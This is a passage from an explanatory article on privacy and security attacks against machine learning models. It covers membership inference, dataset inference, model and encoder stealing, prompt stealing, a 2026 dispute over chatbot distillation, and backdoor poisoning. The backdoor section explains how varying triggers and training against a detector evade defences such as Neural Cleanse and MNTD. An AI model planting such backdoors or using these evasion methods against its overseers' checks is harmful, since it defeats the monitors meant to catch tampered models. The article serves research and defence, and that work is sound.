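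The number of training pictures mattered most. With up to 512 celebrity portraits, even the attacker who only collected pictures reached an AUC above 0.95 against two types of GAN. With 20,000 portraits, the same attack was much weaker, and against two other types it was barely better than guessing. The attacks did better when all of a person's portraits were in the training set. With intensive-care records, even an attacker who had the parameters got useful results only up to about 8,000 patients, though medical datasets are often no larger than that.

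Chen and colleagues also tried differential privacy, which adds random noise during training. Its strength is measured by a number, ε. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of about e^ε, which is 2.7 when ε = 1. To keep the portraits presentable, the team had to add so little noise that ε was above ten billion. The training still technically counted as differentially private, but it gave no meaningful guarantee. The attack nevertheless became less effective, and training took ten times as long.

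### One member among a thousand strangers

Most of these results are averages over many records. Carlini, Chien and colleagues, most of them at Google, objected in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that such averages hide what matters for privacy. They compared two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses for everyone else, and the other is right 50.05% of the time for anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first is a serious privacy violation for the people it identifies, while the second is useless to an attacker.

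The team then tested the simplest real attack, which labels records with a low loss as training data, on a well-trained CIFAR-10 model. It was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Its success came from pictures with a very high loss, which were certain to be non-members. The threshold attack in *ML-Leaks* probably shares this weakness, since it also applies one cut-off to both easy and difficult records.

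Carlini and colleagues proposed reporting an attack's true positive rate at a low false positive rate. This is the share of members the attack finds when it mislabels only a small fixed share of non-members, such as 0.1%, as members. This measure can reverse a ranking based on average accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the method of Shokri and colleagues had an average accuracy of 74.5% and found 1.6% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, while another older attack had an average accuracy of 54.5% and found 4.7%.

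The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) calibrates its test to each record. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without it. For each model, the attacker takes the probability *p* it assigns to the record's correct answer and converts it to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which roughly follows a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the values from models trained with the record and another to the values from models trained without it. The attacker then measures how much better the target model's value fits the first curve than the second.

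Suppose an odd photograph scores around 4 in models trained with it and around −1 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1. If the hospital's model gives it a 3 (*p* = 0.95), that score is about 1,800 times as likely if the photograph is a member than if it isn't. A textbook melanoma might score 5 with training and 4.5 without. If the hospital's model gives it a 5 (*p* = 0.99), that score is only 1.1 times as likely for a member. An attack based on the loss alone would still rank the textbook melanoma as the more likely member, because its loss is lower.

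With 256 shadow models, LiRA identified 27.6% of the CIFAR-100 records used in training, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Researchers still widely regard it as the best black-box attack at very low false positive rates, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026).

Low false positive rates matter because in real life most candidates are not members. Let *s* be the share of members among the candidates, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. Then

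precision = TPR × *s* / (TPR × *s* + FPR × (1 − *s*)).

In the experiments, *s* was usually one half. If an insurer had photographs of a million people, 1,000 of whom were in the hospital's training data, *s* would be 0.001. The table applies the error rates measured on CIFAR-100 to this case.

| Attack | TPR | FPR | Members found | Others accused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem and colleagues, one shadow model | 95% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
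| LiRA, moderate threshold | 27.6% | 0.1% | 276 | 999 | 22% |
| LiRA, strict threshold | 11.2% | 0.001% | 112 | 10 | 92% |

The first attack had a precision of 95% in the laboratory, but here 98 of every 100 records it labels as members were not in the training data, even though the model it attacked was far more overfitted than LiRA's. The strict version of LiRA misses almost nine in ten members, but its list is accurate enough that an insurer could act on it.

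Background knowledge makes an attacker's guesses more precise. By the same formula, the moderate version of LiRA has a precision of 97% if the insurer already knows that a customer belongs to a group in which one person in ten is in the training data. An attack with too high a false positive rate for mass screening may therefore still be useful against one person whom the attacker already suspects of being in the data.

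Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag records that merely resemble one used in training. If the hospital trained on one photograph of a mole, the attack may also flag a second photograph of the same mole. This error hardly matters to the patient, whose private information is revealed either way, but it matters a great deal to an investigator who has to show a judge that the hospital used the exact picture in question.

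### How dates misled researchers on language models

A CIFAR model trains in about six minutes, so an attacker can train 256 shadow models, but nobody can retrain a large language model hundreds of times. Large language models are also usually trained in one pass over trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), so a single paragraph leaves little trace.

Even so, several teams reported success. One well-known method, Min-K% Prob, uses only the least likely words in a passage, on the theory that a passage from the training data should contain few words to which the model gives a very low probability. In a test with Wikipedia articles from before 2023 as members and later articles as non-members, the AUC was about 0.7.

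In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) suspected that the method was detecting the date. Dziedzic is the paper's CISPA author, and the others were at Carnegie Mellon University, the company DatologyAI, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. The team used Pythia, a family of open language models with known training data. Those data come from the Pile, a large text collection that includes a validation set of similar passages the developers kept out of training. When the team compared Wikipedia passages from the training and validation sets, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

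They then replaced the supposed members with old Wikipedia passages from the validation set. Neither group had been in the training data, so a valid test should have found no difference, but the AUC was again 0.7. The method was separating old articles from new ones, which anyone can do by looking for mentions of recent events. Another group independently reached the same conclusion at about the same time.

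Researchers have since built fairer tests. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches members and non-members on three characteristics, removes non-members that turn up in the training text, and covers later stages of training as well as the first. The best of 18 attacks had an AUC of 0.68, and specially selected mathematical texts were much easier to detect than anything else. An AUC of 0.68 is better than guessing, but AUC averages over all false positive rates, including ones too high to be useful, so it doesn't show whether an attack can identify a single text with confidence. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) calls for broader benchmarks in place of the usual measures.

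New attacks continue to appear, including one from 2026 that needs only black-box access. *Pop Quiz Attack* attributes the difficulty of identifying training records to the large amount of training text and the overlap between members and non-members, neither of which is likely to go away as models grow.

### Testing a whole collection

The novelist has thousands of paragraphs, and a company probably used either all of them or none, so she doesn't need to know whether it used a particular one. Dataset inference uses this fact to combine weak signals from many records. *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (2019) had already suggested that regulators test whole sets of records in this way.

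Suppose paragraphs used in training (members) score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than non-members. That gap is too small to classify a single paragraph reliably, since it gives an AUC of about 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5. But chance differences between the group averages shrink as the groups grow. With 100 paragraphs in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time, and with 1,000 in each group, about four times in a million.

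Maini and colleagues turned this into a procedure for use in a dispute. The novelist gives a neutral arbiter her published chapters and a second set of texts that the company can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The arbiter splits both sets in two and computes 52 membership scores for each text in the first halves. Different scores work for different kinds of text, so the arbiter fits a linear model that weights the scores to separate the published chapters from the drafts. The arbiter then applies these weights to the second halves and tests whether the average results for the chapters and drafts differ. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the company had not used the chapters.

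The team tried the method on 20 parts of the Pile, using 1,000 passages from each that were in the training data and 1,000 that were not. All 20 p-values were below the threshold of 0.1, many as low as 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the parts, about 100 passages were enough. When the team compared two sets of passages that were both absent from the training data, no p-value fell below 0.1. The method worked better on larger models.

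The threshold of 0.1 is stricter in practice than one false alarm in ten, because it applies to a combination of ten p-values. The team repeated the test with ten random splits and combined the results with the formula 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₀). Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, so the p-values have to average about 0.01 or less to meet the threshold.

The greater difficulty is finding the second set of texts. It must be private, and it must resemble the published texts in every way except that the model was not trained on it. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that the source of a collection may no longer exist, so no more texts can be drawn from it. Drafts are an imperfect substitute because authors and editors change them before publication. The arbiter also needs the model's loss on each text, which a company may not want to provide.

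### From diffusion models to autoregressive ones

Dataset inference has produced its most striking results on image generators. Many commercial generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step. At the 2025 CVPR conference on computer vision, Dubiński and colleagues presented CDI, a version of dataset inference for these models. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that CDI needs at least 200 images from a collection.

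Three CISPA researchers (Kowalczuk, Boenisch and Dziedzic) and Jan Dubiński of the Warsaw University of Technology and the Polish institute NASK wrote this later paper on image autoregressive models, a newer kind of generator. These models build a picture as a language model builds a text, predicting one token or group of tokens after another, and are faster than diffusion models of similar quality. The team tested 11 of them, all trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs.

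The best attack designed for language models identified only 16.7% of training images at a false positive rate of 1%. Kowalczuk and colleagues then used a feature that language models lack. An image model of this kind can predict a picture's tokens with or without a label such as "goldfish", and the difference between the two predictions is a better indicator of membership than either prediction alone. Using this difference, their attack identified 94.6% of the most vulnerable model's training images. Comparable attacks on diffusion models identified 6.4%.

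Even that attack would be a poor tool for mass screening. With 1,000 members among a million candidates, a false positive rate of 1% means about 9,990 false accusations and a precision of 9%. But the signal across a whole collection is so strong that dataset inference needed as few as four images, at a stricter significance level of 0.01. Larger models leaked more. MAR was the most private design, and the team thinks this is because it contains a small diffusion model.

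### Would it convince a judge?

The New York Times has sued OpenAI, and Getty Images has sued the image-generator company Stability AI, over the use of their work as training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that dataset inference can't prove such use, although it seems suited to these disputes. The lead author is Jie Zhang of ETH Zurich, not CISPA's Yang Zhang.

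A plaintiff has to show that the test would rarely accuse an innocent company. Strictly, this requires knowing how the same model would have behaved if the developer had trained it without the plaintiff's work. Researchers can train such models in a laboratory and count the false positives. But they don't know the rest of a commercial model's training data, and retraining the model would cost far too much, so nobody can measure the test's false positive rate for that model.

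Testing the method on other texts that are certainly not in the training data doesn't solve the problem. Texts written after the model's release differ in date, the flaw that Maini and colleagues exposed. Unpublished drafts also fail, because once a novel is out, reviewers quote it, fans discuss it and other writers imitate it. A model trained on all of that, but never on the novel itself, may still respond differently to the published chapters than to the drafts. The test would then wrongly indicate that the company had trained on the book.

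The objection holds for anyone who needs proof that would hold up in court. The tests on the Pile don't resolve it, because the developers had split those passages at random, and a novelist's published chapters and discarded drafts are not a random split of the same material. Dataset inference can still give her a reason to investigate further.

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that would be sound. In the first, a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it. Later it compares the probability the model assigns to that number with the probabilities for 999 other random ones. If the model was never trained on the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank first, so the chance of a false accusation is at most 1 in 1,000. In general, if the owner accepts any of the top *k* places among *N* candidates, the chance is at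 most *k*/*N*. The calculation requires no knowledge of the training data and no retraining. Neither this method nor the second, a watermark that the owner adds before publication, works for material already in circulation.

The third is training-data extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the work. A model is extremely unlikely to produce a long passage word for word unless it was trained on it, so the plaintiff doesn't need to estimate a false positive rate.

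Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered training images by giving a model the first part of an image's tokens and letting it complete the rest. With 5,000 generated images, they recovered 698 training images from the largest VAR model, and 36 and 5 from the largest models of two other types. An earlier attack on a diffusion model could supply only a text prompt, and it needed 175 million generated images to find 50 training images.

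The user must already have part of the image, so the method is more useful to an owner seeking proof that an image was used in training than to an attacker trying to steal unknown images. It gives most owners no proof, because it recovered 698 of ImageNet's about 1.3 million training images, or roughly 1 in 1,800.

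## Can a model be copied through its public interface?

Model stealing, also called model extraction, means training a copy of a model from its answers to queries, and it needs only black-box access. The hospital's 10,000 laboratory diagnoses would have cost a million euros at 100 euros each. A competitor with an ordinary account can upload its own photographs, save the probabilities the website returns, and train a model on these pairs.

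This is ordinary supervised learning, with the victim's answers as labels. The hospital's own loss, −ln *p*, uses only the probability of the correct diagnosis. The competitor doesn't know the correct diagnosis, but has the victim's whole list of probabilities, and the usual loss for a copy uses all of them:

*L* = −Σ *yₖ* ln *ŷₖ*

Here *yₖ* is the probability that the victim gives to class *k*, *ŷₖ* is the copy's probability for the same class, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the hospital's model returns 0.81 for melanoma, 0.15 for a harmless mole and 0.04 for anything else, while the half-trained copy returns 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss is then 0.94. It reaches its minimum of 0.58 when the copy returns the same three numbers as the hospital's model, so the copy also learns to reproduce the victim's uncertainty and mistakes.

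### Knockoff Nets

The competitor may not have any photographs of skin. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) tested whether unrelated pictures would work. Fritz was at CISPA, and the other two were at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. They trained four image classifiers as victims, then attacked each one as an outsider who didn't know its training data, its design or what its output classes meant. The attacker sent 60,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

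| What the victim recognises | Share of its classes also in ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Copy, random queries | Copy, adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 44.6% |

With randomly chosen pictures, the copies reached between 82% and 96% of their victims' accuracy. The bird result is the most surprising, because ImageNet has no pictures of most of the 200 species. No species is correct for a picture of a teapot, but the probabilities a bird classifier returns for it presumably still reveal which colours and shapes the classifier associates with which species.

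The eye-disease result is weaker than "82% of the victim's accuracy" suggests. The test set had equal numbers of pictures from the five grades, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The victim beat guessing by 38 percentage points and the copy by 28, which is 73% of the victim's margin. All the copies also started from a network trained on ImageNet, so they could already recognise edges, textures and shapes. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), a re-examination of the attack, lists this pretraining among the attack's assumptions, along with a service that always returns the complete list of probabilities.

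In the adaptive strategy, the attacker sorts the pictures into categories and changes the odds of drawing from each category after every answer. A category becomes more likely if the victim is confident about its pictures, if the answers vary, and if the copy still gets them wrong. Against the bird classifier, the attacker drew mostly pictures of birds and other animals. The gain was small with unrelated pictures, but large when the attacker's collection of 2.2 million included the victim's own training pictures. In that case, the attack on the bird classifier needed only 10,000 queries to match what random queries achieved with 60,000. Random queries worked better against the eye-disease model, which was confident about every picture and so gave the attacker no useful feedback.

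Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that estimates characteristics of faces. Such services charged one or two dollars per 1,000 pictures at the time. For about 30 dollars, the team obtained copies with 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy. They had no access to the company's test data, so to test the copies they collected the service's answers on about 5,000 pictures and screened them by hand. The figures therefore partly measure how often the copy agreed with the service, which is easier than estimating the face's characteristics correctly.

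Some later attacks generate their queries instead of using real pictures. They need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). An attacker with a large collection of photographs therefore has little reason to use these later attacks.

The hospital could try to slow the competitor down with its limit of 1,000 uploads a day per account. One account would need two months to send 60,000 queries, but 60 accounts can send them in a day.

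### Prediction poisoning

Another defence, revealing less in each answer, worked poorly. For the classifier of 256 objects, copies trained on probabilities rounded to two decimal places were 99% as accurate as copies trained on unrounded ones. Copies trained only on the name of the most likely class were still 76% to 84% as accurate.

In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried changing the model's answers so that a copy trained on them learns in the wrong direction. A thief uses the probabilities in those answers to compute how to adjust the copy's parameters. The defence looks for a change to the probabilities that greatly alters this adjustment but is small enough to keep them useful to honest customers.

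The true answer is *y* and the altered one is *ỹ*. The matrix *G* contains the derivatives of each class's log probability with respect to the copy's parameters, so *Gᵀy* is the direction in which the true answer would move those parameters. The service chooses *ỹ* to make the angle between *Gᵀỹ* and *Gᵀy* as large as possible. The entries of *ỹ* must still add up to 1, and the total change, Σ|*yₖ* − *ỹₖ*|, must stay below a limit ε. The service can't see the copy, so it computes *G* on a stand-in with random parameters.

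Suppose the copy in the hospital example has just three adjustable numbers, a score for each diagnosis, and starts by giving each diagnosis a probability of one third. The direction of its next step is then the three probabilities in the hospital's answer, each minus one third.

| Answer sent to the customer | Melanoma | Mole | Anything else | Direction of the copy's next step | Angle to the correct direction |
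|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.04 | +0.48, −0.18, −0.29 | 0° |
| Slightly altered | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.28 | +0.27, −0.22, −0.05 | 27° |
| Strongly altered | 0.405 | 0.075 | 0.52 | +0.07, −0.26, +0.19 | 82° |

To get these answers, the service first works out which class would mislead the copy most if it had a probability of 1, which here is "anything else". It then mixes that false answer into the true one, so that it makes up a quarter of the result in the second row and half in the third. At more than 90°, the copy would get worse with each step.

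The slightly altered answer still gives melanoma as the diagnosis, so a doctor who reads only the diagnosis is unaffected. But the stated probability of "anything else" has risen from 4% to 28%, which misinforms a doctor who uses the probabilities to decide which patient to see first. The strongly altered answer gives the wrong diagnosis. The service's operator doesn't know which customers are trying to copy the model, so it has to alter everyone's answers.

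Orekondy and colleagues tested the defence on six classifiers, with 50,000 queries per attack. On handwritten digits, it cut the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the service lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. On bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the service's fell by two points. Random noise did much more damage to the service for the same protection.

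The best countermeasure they found was to ignore the probabilities and train the copy only on the most likely class. One variant of the defence never changes that class, and against it the countermeasure in the best case restored all of the copy's accuracy. The full version changes the top class for some pictures, and on CIFAR-10 it left the copy 9 points less accurate despite the countermeasure. So once a thief knows about the defence, the remaining protection comes from wrong answers, some of which go to honest customers.

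Attacks and defences have both improved since. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) presents an attack that needs only the model's top predicted class, and tests it against prediction poisoning. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) describes a successor to that defence that misdirects the copy's training more strongly.

### Stealing encoders

Many companies now sell access to encoders, which turn a picture or text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that describes its content. Similar pictures get similar lists. The encoder doesn't classify anything itself, so a customer trains a small classifier on the embeddings, which takes far fewer labelled examples than building a model from scratch. Training a good encoder is expensive. SimCLR, a well-known method, used 128 of Google's specialised AI processors.

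An embedding contains much more information than a few class probabilities, which makes an encoder more useful to customers but also easier to copy. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in *Can't Steal?*. Four of the five authors, including Backes and Yang Zhang, were at CISPA, and Ning Yu was at Salesforce Research. They attacked a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, using only pictures of house numbers as queries. The classifier built on the stolen encoder agreed with the original 51% of the time. When the target returned only class labels, agreement was 19%. Guessing among ten classes would give about 10%.

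That attack simply trained the copy to minimise the squared difference between its embedding of each picture and the victim's. Sha and colleagues then developed Cont-Steal, which also compares different pictures with each other. It makes two altered versions of each picture, such as a crop and a recoloured one, and sends one to the victim and one to the copy. For picture *i*, the loss is

*l*(*i*) = −ln [ *S*(*i*, *i*) / (Σₖ *S*(*i*, *k*) + Σₖ≠ᵢ *C*(*i*, *k*)) ]

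*S*(*i*, *k*) is large when the copy's embedding of picture *i* is similar to the victim's embedding of picture *k*. *C*(*i*, *k*) compares the copy's own embeddings of the two pictures in the same way. Lowering the loss moves the copy's embedding of each picture closer to the victim's embedding of that picture and away from the embeddings of all the others. Each answer from the victim therefore helps position every other picture in the batch, so the thief gets more information from the same number of queries.

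Cont-Steal raised accuracy on the customer's task from 45.7% to 71.4% when the thief used STL-10, a different collection of photographs, to copy the CIFAR-10 encoder. It helped less when the thief already had the victim's training pictures. As defenses, Sha and colleagues tried adding noise to the embeddings, rounding them, watermarking them and returning only their largest entries. The last of these weakened the attack most, but it also made the embeddings much less useful to honest customers.

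Later in 2023, *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence that is meant to avoid that drawback by treating customers differently. It is based on the observation that an honest customer usually has one task, such as sorting photographs of clothes, and so gets embeddings from one small region of the space of possible embeddings. A thief who wants to copy the whole encoder needs embeddings from all over that space. Boenisch and Dziedzic were the paper's CISPA authors, and the others were at the Warsaw University of Technology, two of them also with other Polish institutions.

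The service divides the space into "buckets", so that similar embeddings usually fall into the same one, and tracks the share *c* of buckets that each customer has filled. It then adds random noise to the customer's embeddings, with a standard deviation of

σ = λ((α/λ)^(*c*/β) − 1).

The service chooses α, the amount of noise a customer gets after filling a share β of the buckets, and a small λ keeps the noise low until then. With α = 5, β = 0.9 and λ = 0.000001, a customer who has filled a tenth of the buckets gets noise of 0.000005, too little to notice. The noise rises to 0.005 when half the buckets are full and to about 5 when nine tenths are.

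A thief could get around this by opening many accounts and using each for one narrow kind of picture. The service therefore also applies a separate random transformation to each account's embeddings, such as shuffling the order of the numbers or adding constants. An honest customer's classifier works just as well on shuffled numbers, as long as the shuffling never changes. But a thief can't combine embeddings from two accounts without working out how they correspond, which takes extra queries and computation. Dubiński and colleagues report that the stolen encoder is worse even after that.

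The defense's weak point is its assumption that honest customers have narrow tasks. A picture agency that wants to make its whole archive searchable would fill many buckets, so the service would treat it as if it were trying to copy the model.

### Stealing prompts

A prompt is the text a user gives an image generator to describe the desired image. Good prompts can take many attempts to write, and marketplaces such as PromptBase sell them, showing sample images to attract buyers. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2023), which appeared at USENIX Security 2024, was the first study of how to recover the prompt from such an image.

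The study separates a prompt into its subject and its modifiers. In "a lighthouse in a storm, oil painting, dramatic lighting", the last two phrases are modifiers. An ordinary captioning program would describe the lighthouse but miss most of the words that set the style. The study's attack, PromptStealer, therefore has two parts. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes them as a captioning model for the subject and a classifier that identifies the modifiers. PromptStealer beat three simpler methods.

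PromptStealer can recognise only modifiers from a fixed list. *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) removes this limit by generating modifiers during the attack and using feedback from a proxy model to improve the prompt. On prompts from commercial marketplaces, the attack scored 0.81 on a measure of similarity to the original text, beating earlier methods by up to 0.20. Adding noise or a text watermark to the sample images didn't stop it. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) compares several images in the same style to steal templates, which a buyer can reuse with a new subject.

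This attack copies a customer's work and leaves the model itself safe. The thief doesn't need to query the seller's generator, so limiting accounts or queries can't help. A marketplace can hardly sell prompts without showing what they produce.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation is training one model on another's answers with permission. A company might do this to make a small, cheap version of its own large model. *Knockoff Nets* describes distillation as a special case of its attack, in which the copier knows the original's design and training data.

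To copy a chatbot, the copier collects questions and the chatbot's answers, then trains a new model to give a high probability to each successive token of those answers. The copier often gets only the text, without probabilities, much as a classifier may return only its top class. But an answer can have hundreds of tokens, and each serves as a label. If the chatbot also shows its reasoning, the copier gets a worked solution as well as the answer.

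On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, unrelated to CISPA) published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. For example, they say Moonshot used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

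According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies spread their queries across the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is. They also used a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams. When a developer blocked one route, software switched to another.

China's commerce ministry responded the next day. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's report for the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The exchange came shortly before planned talks between the two countries, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US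 claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

The ministry is right about the technique, and the agencies also call it legitimate and useful. They object that the companies broke the developers' terms of use and disguised their accounts to do so. Pointing out that other developers also distil models does not address this objection.

The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development is harder to accept. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Billions of tokens are also few compared with the trillions used in a large model's main training, though they could matter a great deal in the later stages, which use much less data. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between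 late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

This dispute is about access to commercial services, while the German concern that reached CISPA in 2026 is about knowledge transfer to China through research ties.

### Defending against many accounts

Defences that monitor each account separately are weak against a copying campaign spread across many accounts, because a thousand accounts can each stay below a daily limit and ask about one narrow subject. The per-account transformations in *Bucks for Buckets* are a good defence for encoders. They have no obvious equivalent for chatbots, because a classifier can use a list of numbers in any fixed order, but a person can't read an answer with its words shuffled.

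Prediction poisoning doesn't depend on accounts, because the service alters each answer separately. However, it works by changing probabilities. A chatbot that returns only text doesn't provide these, but it could change the text itself. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend something similar, advising developers to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers so that the stolen data are less useful.

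Altering only the answers given to suspects spares most honest customers, but the developer has to identify the suspects correctly. A wrongly suspected programmer would get worse code without knowing why. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies already look for such countermeasures by checking the quality of the answers they collect.

The agencies' recommendation that model developers, cloud companies and resellers share information fits the problem better. A campaign that looks like ordinary use to each company may stand out when they compare their records. None of the academic defences described here works this way. University researchers would find such an approach difficult to test because they would need confidential customer data from several competing companies.

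Much academic work still studies a simpler situation. *D-ADD* (2025) defends an image classifier against cheap copying. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses the seven-year-old *Knockoff Nets* as one of its two standard attacks. It tests one victim model and one attack per dataset. Results from such experiments are useful for the hospital, but of little use for the case of a company with thousands of accounts and a large budget.

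Even an effective defence mostly makes copying a model more expensive. Orekondy and colleagues found that prediction poisoning made an attacker's queries 10 to 100 times less efficient. A 30-dollar attack would then cost 300 to 3,000 dollars, still far less than the hospital's million euros for diagnoses.

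## What can an attacker do who controls part of the training data?

In data poisoning, an attacker changes part of the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The company that supplies 1,000 of the hospital's photographs with their diagnoses, a tenth of the total, could have any of three aims.

The simplest attack is to make the model less accurate. If the company swaps the labels on its photographs of melanomas and harmless moles, the model learns from contradictory examples and misdiagnoses more patients. The hospital will probably notice, because accuracy also falls on the photographs it kept out of the training.

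The company could instead plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a photograph. Or the company could hijack the model by teaching it a second task, such as recognising faces, and then use the hospital's website to perform that task. In both cases, the model must stay good at diagnosing skin lesions, since the hospital wouldn't put a bad model online.

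### Why test accuracy misses a backdoor

Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, describe the training of a backdoored model as minimising the sum of two losses, one on clean inputs and one on triggered inputs:

*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*) − Σ ln *p*(*z* | *A*(*xⱼ*))

The first sum runs over the clean pictures *xᵢ* with their correct labels *yᵢ*. The second runs over the triggered pictures, where *A*(*xⱼ*) is picture *xⱼ* with the trigger pasted in and *z* is the label the attacker wants.

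An attacker who trains the model can minimise this sum directly. If the attacker only supplies data, the hospital's training program does the minimising, because it lowers the loss on every photograph it receives, including the triggered ones. If the model gives "harmless" a probability of 0.01 on a triggered melanoma that the company has labelled harmless, the loss on that picture is 4.6. With 1,000 such pictures among 10,000, learning the trigger lowers the average loss by almost 0.46, which is a large reduction from learning one simple rule.

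The hospital's test photographs don't contain the trigger, so test accuracy measures only how well the model does on clean pictures. The hospital can't add the trigger to its tests because it doesn't know what the trigger is. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels, each black or white, can have about 34 million patterns. Even on a picture of only 28 by 28 pixels, the patch can sit in 576 places, which makes about 19 billion possible triggers.

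Language models have the same problem. The trigger can be a word, a random string, a writing style or a sentence structure, according to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026).

### Triggers that change

Early backdoor attacks used one fixed trigger, such as a white square always in the same corner, and detectors relied on this. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch that makes the model assign every picture to that class. It reports a backdoor if one class needs a much smaller patch than the others. Another detector, STRIP, blends each incoming picture with several clean ones. The predicted class then varies for an ordinary picture but tends to stay the same for a picture with the trigger, because the trigger still shows through.

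A model attacked with a fixed trigger was also easy to repair. A defender who found one triggered picture could cut out the trigger, paste it into correctly labelled pictures and retrain the model on them.

Salem's team, from CISPA, Microsoft Research and Rutgers University, made the triggers vary. In the simplest of three versions, each triggered picture gets a random pattern at one of several places. In the other two, a small neural network generates the patterns, and the most advanced version can produce a trigger for any class at any of the allowed places. Because the model learns many triggers, a search for one fixed patch fails. The team also planted a backdoor for every class, so no class stood out.

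The attacks succeeded on about 100% of triggered pictures in all three datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces. With backdoors for every class, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures was 92.0% to 92.1%, compared with 92.4% for a clean model. On the digits, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, and on the faces the backdoored models were slightly more accurate than the clean one.

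| Defence | What it examines | Result against changing triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The model | Judged every backdoored model clean |
| ABS | The model | Found no backdoor |
| MNTD | The model, using classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models | 74% to 98% of the classifiers raised an alarm |
| STRIP | Each input | Could not reliably separate triggered from clean pictures for some target classes |
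| Februus | Each input, from which it removes the most influential region | The attack still worked 72% to 82% of the time, against 0.25% for a fixed trigger |

The paper's abstract lists MNTD among the defences that the attack bypasses, but MNTD detected most of the models at first. The team then added a similar detector to the training and penalised the model whenever that detector flagged it. After this, only one of MNTD's 50 classifiers raised an alarm. The attacker needed only a classifier of the same kind trained on different data, not the defender's own classifiers.

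In most of these experiments the attacker controlled the whole training process. This is closer to the situation of a hospital that buys a finished model than to that of one that buys photographs to train its own. In a test on handwritten digits where the attacker could only add data, the attack again had a 100% success rate, with about 10% of the data poisoned.

The company supplies exactly a tenth of the training data, but it would have to put a trigger into all 1,000 of its photographs. A hospital that sent a few of them for a second diagnosis would soon find melanomas labelled as harmless.

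As a defence, Salem and colleagues tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, losing unusual details such as triggers. It stopped the attack on the digits and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy by 4.8 points, and the attack still worked about three quarters of the time.

### Giving a model a second job

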